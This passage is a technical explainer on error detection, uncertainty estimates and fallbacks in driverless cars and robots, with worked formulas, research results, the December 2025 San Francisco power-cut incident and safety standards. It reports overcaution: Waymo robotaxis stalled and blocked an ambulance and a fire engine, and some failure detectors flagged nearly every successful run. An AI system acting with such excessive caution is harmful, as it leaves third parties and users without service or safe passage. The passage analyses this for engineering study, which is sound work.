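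The share of warnings that are right depends on the error rate $e$, the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$, which here count situations, such as an obstacle in the road, and not pixels:

$$p = \frac{ed}{ed+(1-e)f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 70% of errors and raises a false alarm in 5% of the situations that the network judges correctly.

| Error rate | Share of warnings that are right |
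|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but reducing errors makes each warning less worth acting on, because most of the remaining warnings are false. Reducing errors and detecting them are therefore less separate here than in the formula for unnoticed errors. A team that makes its network much more accurate also needs a lower false-alarm rate or a less harmful fallback.

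### From uncertain pixels to a manoeuvre

Suppose a horse stands 40 metres ahead of a car, and the segmentation network marks most of the horse's pixels as uncertain. Single uncertain pixels are common along kerbs and other boundaries, so the software first looks for connected regions large enough to matter. It then uses depth measurements, or the position of the camera, to work out where on the road each region lies. It can ignore uncertain pixels in the sky. The horse's region lies across the lane, so the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, treats it as a possible obstacle. The planner looks for a path around the region and brakes if it finds none.

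Each of these steps can delay or lose the warning. If the software filters out flicker by waiting until a region has persisted for five frames, it delays the warning by a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second. A filter that discards small regions will also discard a distant pedestrian who covers only four pixels.

The system can also trigger the fallback when the segmentation as a whole is too unreliable. *Learning Uncertainty For Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation In Autonomous Driving* (Besnier, Picard and Briot, 2021) proposes doing this whenever the system cannot guarantee a target accuracy. A second network is trained to estimate the segmentation network's uncertainty, so the segmentation network only has to segment. On CamVid, a dataset of driving images, this method needed much less computation than Monte Carlo dropout and scored better on safety-oriented measures, especially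 in images with glare. These tests measured the quality of the trigger, but how much safety it adds depends on the manoeuvre that follows.

### The distance needed to stop

A car travelling at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ during a delay $t$ before the brakes act. If it then slows at a constant rate $a$, it stops after a total distance of

$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes that the car can slow by 6 metres per second every second on dry asphalt and by 2 on snow.

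| Speed | Delay | Distance on dry asphalt | Distance on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 20 m | 52 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 37 m | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 0.3 s | 73 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 1.5 s | 106 m | 235 m |

With either delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop before the horse on dry asphalt but not on snow. The weather that makes the segmentation less accurate also lengthens the braking distance. To stop within 40 metres on snow with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car must already be travelling at 43 km/h or less. It therefore helps to slow down as soon as uncertainty rises across the image, before there is a particular obstacle to brake for.

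The detection method causes only part of the delay. At the processing speed that Williams and colleagues measured for Monte Carlo dropout, a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres while the network processes one image, though it would travel further with weaker hardware. The car travels about 14 metres if the system waits a second to check that a warning persists.

### What each fallback requires

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), mentions three possible responses to a warning: handing control to a less capable but safe system, handing it to a person, or entering a fail-safe mode. The table divides these into more specific responses for a road vehicle.

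| Fallback | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Time before the hazard, and traffic that can adapt | The car is still too fast to stop |
| Stop | Room to brake, and a place where standing still is safe | The car blocks the road or another vehicle hits it |
| Choose another path | A free route that the system is certain about | The uncertain region covers every route |
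| Consult a second sensor | A sensor that works when the first does not | Fog or dirt affects both sensors |
| Ask a person | A safe state while waiting, a connection and a free helper | The answer comes late or is wrong |

Rahman and colleagues describe one system that checked a network's segmentation of the road using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system found the road boundaries from the shape of the ground and compared the area between them with the network's segmentation. Another system used a robot's earlier visits to a place to predict how well pedestrian detection would work there, and allowed or refused autonomous driving accordingly. Refusing before the journey starts leaves the most time for a fallback, but the robot must have visited the place before.

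Whether a stop is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that if a truck requested help and got no response, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached a safe fallback state.

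An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying until it can land. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that prepares a drone's fallback during normal flight. Large models that interpret images and text look for possible landing places, such as the roofs of buildings, and for dangers to avoid, such as heat or construction work. These models are too slow to use in an emergency, so the system stores their answers. When the drone needs to land, the system only has to plan a path to a stored site, which it can do quickly. In a simulated city, its landing plans succeeded more often and were safer than those of two other methods. The system was also tested on a real drone.

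### Experiments with complete systems

*DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) measured what happens when a robot's controller uses an uncertainty estimate directly, without a separate alarm. A simulated wheeled robot had to circle a couch without hitting it or the walls. The controller started without a model of how the robot would move in response to each command, so neural networks learned this as the robot drove.

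For each possible command, the controller computes a quantity $B$, which is positive if the command keeps the robot safe. The learned model gives an expected value and a variance for $B$, and the controller accepts a command only if

$$\mathbb{E}[B] - \zeta - c\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[B]} \ge 0$$

where $\zeta$ is a fixed margin. The factor $c$ depends on the probability of safety that the designers demand. It is 0 for a probability of 50% and 1.28 for 90%. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[B] - \zeta$ is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the controller subtracts 0.38 and accepts the command. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it subtracts 0.64 and has to find another command, such as a wider turn.

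The researchers ran the robot around the couch 20 times. They defined the error rate as the share of control steps that failed, counting only steps in which a safety condition limited the robot's choice. The rate was 0.242 when the controller ignored uncertainty, and the table gives the rates for controllers that used uncertainty.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | 50% demanded | 70% demanded | 90% demanded |
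|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.089 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| DEUP, a second network that predicts the first one's errors | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| DADEE, which combines an anchored ensemble with DEUP | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

Accounting for uncertainty probably explains only part of the fall from 0.242 to 0.003. In the first column, at 50%, $c$ is zero, so by the printed formula the controller ignores the variance there too, yet DADEE's error rate was only 0.044. This is probably because DADEE averages the predictions of several networks, which makes its predictions more accurate. DEUP predicts with a single network, and at 50% it did little better than the controller that ignored uncertainty. If so, DADEE's better predictions cut the error rate by a factor of about 5.5, and its margin for uncertainty cut it by a further factor of about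 15. The error rate doesn't reflect the drawbacks of caution, such as longer laps, and a simulated room is much simpler than a street.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured how much a safety check increased overcautious driving. Its driving system had a learned planner and a fallback layer that checked each planned path. The layer replaced a path if, for example, it left the drivable surface, crossed the predicted movement of another road user or required steering too abrupt for the car to perform. In simulation, the fallback layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but it increased passive behaviour, in which the car drives too cautiously, by 29.5%. The checks use rules instead of a confidence score, so they can catch a bad path that the planner produced with full confidence. However, they depend on the perception system's output, so they would miss a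 horse that the network confidently labelled as road.

A better detector can make the whole system worse. *Centaur* (2025) tested several uncertainty measures with a network that plans a car's path directly from sensor data. When uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a fallback layer replaced the planned path with a conservative one. With every measure, the fallback lowered the driving score, which combines safety with progress along the route. The measure that identified failures best also triggered the fallback most often, and the car scored lower with it than with a less effective measure.

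*Centaur* got better results by using the same uncertainty to adjust the network. Its method, test-time training, briefly trains the planner on the current scene to reduce its uncertainty before it chooses a path. This improved the safety parts of the score while the car still made good progress. With this method, the best failure detector also gave the best driving score. A conservative fallback would do better if the score gave less weight to progress. Even so, the ranking of detectors changed with the response, which supports judging a detector together with its fallback.

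### Failure detection for learned robot policies

Many recent robot arms use a learned policy, a network that converts camera images directly into movements. Because the policy produces no separate segmentation to check, these robots need a warning about the whole task, such as that the arm is about to drop a pot. Failures are also too varied for engineers to list in advance.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successful runs. It trains a network to give low scores to situations like those in successful demonstrations and high scores to unfamiliar ones. The system flags a failure when the score exceeds a threshold, which is the average score at that moment across a set of successful runs, plus a margin. The threshold changes over time because a score that is normal while an arm reaches for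 an object may be a sign of trouble once the arm should be holding it.

The margin comes from conformal prediction. If a new successful run resembles the calibration runs, the probability that its score ever exceeds the threshold is at most $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. This limits how often successful runs trigger false alarms, but it doesn't limit missed failures or the share of warnings that are wrong. For example, if 2% of runs fail and a detector with $\alpha = 5\%$ catches 70% of them, only 22% of its warnings are right (second row of the first table).

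Xu and colleagues tested several scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs, and on two tasks with real robot arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, with 50 runs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. For example, a detector that catches 76% of failures and raises false alarms on 24% of successful runs has a balanced accuracy of 76%. Using the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A designer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat less.

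Their score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds to compute at each step. STAC, a rival method that compares 256 possible action sequences, took 1.45 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 20 metres. In simulation, STAC usually flagged failures after an average successful run would have finished. An operator who gets a warning that late can check the result but cannot save the task.

Distributional shift caused many false alarms on the real robots. The researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green cloth when it had trained only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most detectors became overcautious, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions is meant to correct this, but it requires operating the robot in those conditions first. Xu and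 colleagues report that many successful runs in the new conditions were slow or jerky, so some of these warnings may have been justified.

*SAFE* (2025) extends failure detection to vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and can attempt tasks they have never practised. It reports that such models succeed 80% to 90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% on new ones. Because these models are meant to handle unfamiliar tasks, a detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would be useless. *SAFE* therefore learns from both successful and failed runs. A small network computes a failure score at each step from the robot model's internal features. For training, people only need to record whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

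The table gives the average AUROC in simulation, both on tasks in the detector's training data and on new tasks. The first row covers only the two robot models that produce token probabilities, while the other rows cover four combinations of model and benchmark.

| Failure score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.558 | 0.616 |
| FAIL-Detect's score, adapted to use failed runs | 0.797 | 0.710 |
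| Distance to stored features | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| *SAFE*, version with memory of earlier steps | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| *SAFE*, version that scores each step and adds the results | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The model's output probabilities gave little indication of failure, but its internal features gave much more. Computing the *SAFE* score added less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten action sequences to check whether they agree slowed one robot model by a factor of 1.5 and another by 2.2.

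The researchers also tested *SAFE* on a real arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They kept three of the tasks out of training. One version of *SAFE* had the best AUROC, and the other was close to the best alternative. In simulation, *SAFE* could often flag a failure early in the run, potentially before a person judged that the robot had failed. The system can then abort the task or let a person take over. The researchers do not know whether one detector would work on different types of robot.

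*SAFECAST* (2026) extends this approach to distributional shift, which vision-language-action models still handle poorly. It studies whether a detector gives more reliable warnings in new conditions when it is trained and calibrated on deliberately altered situations. Such training could reduce the false alarms that Xu and colleagues found, if the alterations resemble the changes the robot will meet.

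### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that this is safe. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in the city that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

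SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with state regulators, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that these stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. That is nearly two long stops per car, or about one for every four dark signals crossed, although some stops may have had other causes. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to move it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

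Much of the harm from this caution fell on other people. SFMTA describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and a car that blocked a fire engine going to a fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because clearing stopped cars from the streets takes time.

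Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Driverless cars generally stop and request help when their uncertainty is high. That works when only a few cars need help at a time, but a power cut can cause hundreds to request it at once.

A backlog of requests can form suddenly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose that 70 helpers serve only the 829 cars in the outage area and spend one minute on each request, so they can answer 70 per minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 14 arrive per minute and cars hardly wait. If each car instead needs help again five minutes after its last answer, the helpers fall behind. Each car then gets an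 answer only every 829/70, or 11.8, minutes, and waits nearly six minutes for a free helper each time. These rates are invented, but they show why a false-alarm rate that is harmless on a normal day can block streets when many alarms have the same cause.

Smith points out that handling the queue poorly can make such delays worse. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately can't choose that order.

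Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, and that cars at dark traffic lights would then not need to contact a helper, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). SFCTA adds that Waymo trained more hotline staff and began sorting problems by urgency.

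These changes imply that many of the requests were false alarms, because the cars' own plan for a dark light was usually good enough. Giving the cars information about the outage can reduce such requests without making them less cautious elsewhere, whereas loosening the threshold would make them less cautious everywhere. But Waymo has not published how often its cars' plans were wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars now make more unnoticed errors at dark lights.

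The fix also addresses only one cause. In November 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo again paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping before deep water may well be right, so better detection might not have helped. The cars needed somewhere to wait without blocking the road, or an earlier warning that kept them off those streets.

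### Remote helpers

Waymo's cars send requests to helpers, who give advice that the driving software can accept or reject. The helpers do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo reports a typical one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters if it is moving towards a hazard. If the car has already stopped, the wait for a free helper matters far more than the transmission delay.

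According to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its driving system resolves most requests for help before a person responds. If so, many warnings need only a few more seconds of observation, for example until a lorry moves out of the way, and waiting briefly is a useful fallback when the car can do so safely.

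A helper can also introduce an error. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. Federal investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a helper. All seven companies had assured the senator that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. The Waymo system accepted a wrong answer to its own request, so the warning alone did not prevent the mistake.

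None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars receive help. Regulators could use the frequency of requests, together with the share in which the car's own plan was wrong, to estimate how many warnings are justified and how many helpers a fleet needs. The frequency alone would not show how well the cars detect their errors, because both an accurate system and an overconfident one could request help rarely.

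### Drivers, trust and displayed uncertainty

In a partly automated car, the fallback is often the driver. Suppose a driver who is reading takes three seconds to look up and begin braking. At 100 km/h, the car travels 83 metres in that time and needs another 64 metres to stop on dry asphalt, so a warning shown 100 metres before an obstacle would be too late, even if the driver responded correctly.

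Continuously displaying the system's uncertainty may help drivers prepare before they have to act. The aim is for people to trust the system as much as its reliability justifies. People stop paying attention if they trust it too much, and take over needlessly or switch it off if they trust it too little.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested such a display in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), with 59 people in a driving simulator. Compared with drivers without the display, those shown how certain the system was took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the system less.

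In the same year, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath reported a related simulator experiment in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*. Drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain had more time before a collision when it failed. They also understood better that the system could make mistakes and, unlike the drivers in the other experiment, rated their trust in it higher.

The displays helped drivers respond in both experiments, but stated trust fell in one and rose in the other. Stated trust is therefore a weak guide to whether people rely on a system appropriately. Their behaviour when the system fails is better evidence, although a simulator cannot reproduce months of uneventful driving, during which attention may decline.

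Looking away from the road is reasonable only if the display gives a warning before nearly every failure. If a system detects 70% of its errors, a driver who has learned to look up only when it signals uncertainty gets no warning of the other 30%. Such a driver may handle those errors worse than one who has no display and watches the road. Whether the benefit of the warnings outweighs this risk depends on the detection rate in the conditions where people drive.

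## How error detection counts as evidence in safety standards and safety cases

A company that builds a robot has to convince regulators and customers that the robot's warnings make it safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers gave credit for detecting failures long before robots used neural networks, but they wrote their rules for electronic hardware, which fails in different ways from neural networks.

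### Diagnostic coverage

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides dangerous failures into those that a system's own checks detect and those that they miss. Diagnostic coverage, $DC$, is the share that the checks detect. If $\lambda_D$ is the rate of dangerous failures, the rate of undetected ones is

$$\lambda_{DU} = \lambda_D(1-DC)$$

The rate of undetected dangerous failures has the same form as the formula for unnoticed errors, $u = e(1-d)$. If a brake controller's memory fails dangerously once per million hours, a check that detects 99% of these failures leaves one undetected failure per 100 million hours.

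Detection counts as evidence of safety only if the system then reaches a safe state in time. ISO 26262, which adapts the general standard to road vehicles, calls the available time the fault-tolerant time interval. If a failed controller can cause harm within 100 milliseconds, a check that runs once a second will detect most failures too late.

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from level A to level D, the strictest. At level D, dangerous faults that escape every check should make up at most 1% of the hardware's failure rate. Engineers conventionally rate diagnostic coverage of 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. On that scale, γ-SSL's detection rates in London, 69% and 85% depending on the threshold, would both be low. The comparison is loose because γ-SSL's rates are based on pixels, while those in the standard are based on component failures.

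### Treating a network's errors as faults

*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, a 2020 paper by Aravantinos and Schlicht from Volkswagen and a self-driving company in Munich, explains where uncertainty estimation fits into this scheme. Safety engineers use some methods during design to reduce the number of failures, and others at run time to detect failures and react to them. The run-time methods, which include uncertainty estimation, leave the failure rate unchanged. Williams makes the same division between reducing errors and detecting them. Engineers turn to run-time methods when they cannot show that better design alone makes failures rare enough.

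Before designing a run-time check, engineers list the faults it has to catch. ISO 26262 lists typical hardware faults and ways to detect them, but it has no such list for neural networks. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore recommend that each project write its own, based on the harm each error could do. For example, "missed pedestrian", "missed bicycle" and "car mistaken for a pedestrian" would be separate entries.

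A monitor can have a high overall detection rate and still miss the most dangerous errors. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors in a test, of which 980 are along kerbs and 20 are missed pedestrians. A monitor that flags every kerb error but none of the missed pedestrians has a detection rate of 98%.

Aravantinos and Schlicht also argue that safety engineers do not need to know what an uncertainty of 0.3 means. A fault is either present or absent, so the engineers can fix a threshold for each fault, run the system on labelled data and count the faults it catches, which gives a diagnostic coverage. This makes the detection rate at a fixed threshold more useful in a safety case than a calibration error or an AUROC.

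The analogy with hardware is weakest in assuming that errors are random. A memory chip can fail at any moment through wear or radiation, and engineers can estimate how often by running many chips for a long time. Ordinary software fails systematically: it gives the same wrong result whenever the same input and internal state recur. Engineers should fix such a failure once they find it, so there is little point in measuring its rate, and standards instead prescribe how to develop and test software.

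A neural network is software, but Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that its errors behave somewhat like random failures. Moving a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the network's output, and nobody can predict which positions will cause an error. This is a fair reason to use statistics, but the resulting error rate depends on the images as well as the network. γ-SSL's error rate was nearly twice as high in the Highlands as in London, whereas a memory chip's failure rate would hardly differ between the two places.

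Chips in different robots rarely fail at the same moment by coincidence. But every robot in a fleet may run the same network, so all of them can make the same error on the first snowy morning of the year. Multiplying the average failure rate by the number of robots gives the expected number of errors, but it doesn't show how many will happen at once.

### Hazards without a fault

A network can label a horse as road even when no part is broken and the code has no mistakes. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this kind. "Triggering condition" is the standard's term for a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the design, such as the presence of the horse.

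The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know of them. If developers know that horses are hazardous, they can train the network to recognise horses, make the car brake for unrecognised objects, or restrict the ODD to roads without horses. They have to search for hazards they do not yet know of, for example by driving in varied conditions.

Error detection could help with unknown hazards, because a monitor that flags unfamiliar objects may flag one that no developer thought of, such as a camel. But developers cannot measure the detection rate on objects they have not thought of. They can only test the monitor on unusual objects that they thought of but left out of its design, and argue that the others are similar.

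ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Its users have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, justify their choice of data and assemble an argument that the system meets the requirements. It also covers measures during operation, since evidence gathered before release may stop being valid as roads and traffic change.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and sets no pass mark for performance. The safety case must define the ODD and cover what happens when the vehicle leaves it. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a company that claims its monitor misses at most 5% of serious errors could regularly label a sample of fleet recordings and treat a higher miss rate as proof that the safety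 case needs repair.

The AMLAS method, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers through building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to deploying it. In the last stage, developers record the model's known erroneous behaviour and show that the surrounding system can tolerate it. They also check during operation that their assumptions about the environment hold. SACE, a companion method from 2022, covers the whole autonomous system and has a separate stage for operation outside the defined conditions.

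ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the whole automated driving system. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers design, testing and the period after deployment, for systems that drive by themselves, whether or not a person is ready to take over. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published.

None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate for a neural network the way ISO 26262 sets targets for hardware, so developers have to propose a figure and justify it.

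### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements for accuracy and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI systems used as safety components of products.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare that level in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The declared accuracy is related to $e$, but the article does not require providers to estimate uncertainty or publish $d$.

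The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. Providers must supply a system in a form that lets overseers understand its limitations, detect and address anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. An uncertainty display could help providers fulfil these duties, but the article does not require one.

It is difficult to establish whether such a display makes oversight effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but only experiments with people can show whether they would press it in time.

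As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date because the technical standards were late. The amendment also changed which robots the two articles cover directly.

| System | How Articles 14 and 15 affect it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification and other uses listed in Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
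| Surgical robot that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Directly, unless medical-device law already gives equivalent protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot, as machinery | Through new requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | Through vehicle rules, which must take the requirements into account | No fixed date |

According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, when the Commission adopts certain detailed vehicle rules concerning AI safety components, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission rather than on car manufacturers, and it leaves open how much of Articles 14 and 15 will end up in the vehicle rules.

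The 2026 amendment also brings error detectors more clearly within the Act. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A learned monitor that stops a surgical robot when its force estimates become unreliable seems to meet this definition. If so, the monitor's provider may have to show that it is accurate and robust.

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until the company significantly changes the design.

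### The UN regulation on automated driving

Driverless cars already need approval under other rules in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval procedures and technical specifications for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A United Nations regulation is meant to give many countries common requirements.

The UN forum on vehicle rules voted for that regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also described the rules as approved. The regulation was not yet in force in early December because a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. It fails if more than a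 fifth of them object, and otherwise takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Manufacturers will have to present a safety case and operate a safety management system to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these two requirements, and on monitoring vehicles in service, than on strict pass-or-fail test methods.

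The forum was also drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the performance requirements specify when a vehicle must enter a "mitigated risk condition", normally a complete stop with the parking brake on, but not how it gets there. In another proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering society SAE asked for the guidance to make clear that after leaving its ODD, a vehicle must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules while doing so, whether or not someone on board could take over.

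A vehicle can do this only if it detects that it has left its ODD, but that doesn't necessarily require its network to estimate uncertainty. A map can show that the vehicle is about to leave the permitted area, and a thermometer can show that the road may be icy. However, a horse on a dry road in daylight may be within the ODD, and the network may still mistake it for road. If a manufacturer relies on uncertainty estimates to detect such errors, the estimates become part of its own safety argument.

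### A short safety argument

A safety argument that relies on error detection needs a measurable target for the detector. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) proposed a procedure for setting one. Developers collect the requirements for the whole application and turn them into acceptance criteria for the uncertainty estimates. They then choose an estimation method, test it against the criteria and search for systematic weaknesses.

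One of their examples is a network that inspects products in a factory and passes doubtful ones to a person. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the factory with a defect. Suppose the network alone would wrongly pass 0.5% of products, and people find every defect among the products it flags. The detection rate, meaning the share of those wrongly passed products that the network flags, must then be above 98%, because 2% of 0.5% is 1 in 10,000.

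The same approach works for a delivery robot whose ODD is the pavements of one town in daylight, wet or dry. An encounter here means that an obstacle is in the robot's path. The argument has to support the claim that segmentation errors lead to a collision in fewer than 7 of every 100,000 encounters.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses the obstacle in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters | Labelled encounters from the town in every season | New street furniture |
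| The monitor flags at least 95% of these errors early enough to stop | Errors that nobody used to train the monitor or set its threshold | Errors in use that differ from those in the test |
| After a warning, the robot stops before the obstacle at least 98% of the time | Braking tests on wet and dry pavements | Worn brakes |
| The robot stops driving when it leaves its ODD | Tests of its map, light sensor and thermometer | A condition that none of these measures |
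| The other claims remain true in service | Regular labelling of recordings from the fleet | Too few recordings to reveal a change |

Let $w$ be the probability that the robot stops in time after a warning. The collision rate is then at most

$$e(1-dw) = 0.001 \times (1 - 0.95 \times 0.98) = 0.000069$$

or 6.9 per 100,000 encounters. Without the monitor, the bound would be 100 per 100,000. Halving the error rate would halve the figure to 3.5, but halving the share of errors that the monitor misses would reduce it only to 4.5, because the robot still sometimes fails to stop after a correct warning.

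The multiplication is valid only if $d$ is the detection rate for the errors the network makes in this town, and $w$ is the stopping rate after the warnings about those errors. For example, if the monitor tends to give its warnings on wet pavements, a braking test with equal numbers of wet and dry runs overestimates $w$.

### How many labelled cases the argument needs

A safety claim seems easier to prove when it is split into an error rate and a detection rate, because two moderate claims replace one extreme one. For example, if a network is wrong on 1 in 10,000 outputs and the monitor misses 1% of those errors, undetected errors occur once in a million outputs.

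By the rule of three, showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent labelled outputs without a single unnoticed error. To show that the monitor misses at most 1% of errors, testers need about 300 errors, all of them flagged. That sounds far easier, but the network makes only one error per 10,000 outputs, so the testers have to label about 3 million outputs to find 300 errors. The two numbers always agree. If $m = 1-d$ is the share of errors missed, then

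$$\underbrace{\frac{3}{m}}_{\text{errors needed}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{e}}_{\text{outputs per error}} = \frac{3}{em} = \frac{3}{u}$$

The division even makes the test slightly longer, because the testers must be confident in two figures at once. If they allow a 2.5% chance of being wrong about each, they need about 370 errors instead of 300, which requires 3.7 million outputs.

Labelling and checking a Cityscapes image took 1.5 hours, so 3 million images would take more than 2,000 years of 40-hour weeks. Automatic labelling can reduce this greatly, but at these error rates, mistakes in the labels could easily outnumber the network's own. Even the target is modest. A camera that records 30 images per second produces a million in about nine hours, so a car that met this target could still have an unnoticed error roughly once per nine hours of driving, though most would last for a single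 image or have no effect on the car's path.

Testing the monitor separately saves labelling only if testers can collect relevant errors in conditions where they are more common. Suppose 1% of the outputs come from heavy rain, where the network is wrong 0.8% of the time. Rain accounts for 80 of the 100 errors per million outputs, and testers can find 300 rain errors by labelling 37,500 outputs from heavy rain. If the monitor flags all 300, at most 0.8 per million of all outputs are unnoticed rain errors.

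The other 20 errors per million occur in dry weather, so the rain test contains none of them. If the monitor missed all 20, the total could reach 20.8 per million, more than twenty times the target. Detection may not work better in dry weather, even though Kang and colleagues found lower AUROCs in bad weather for all three of their segmentation networks. An AUROC covers all errors in a test, and the few that remain in easy conditions could be ones the network makes with high confidence.

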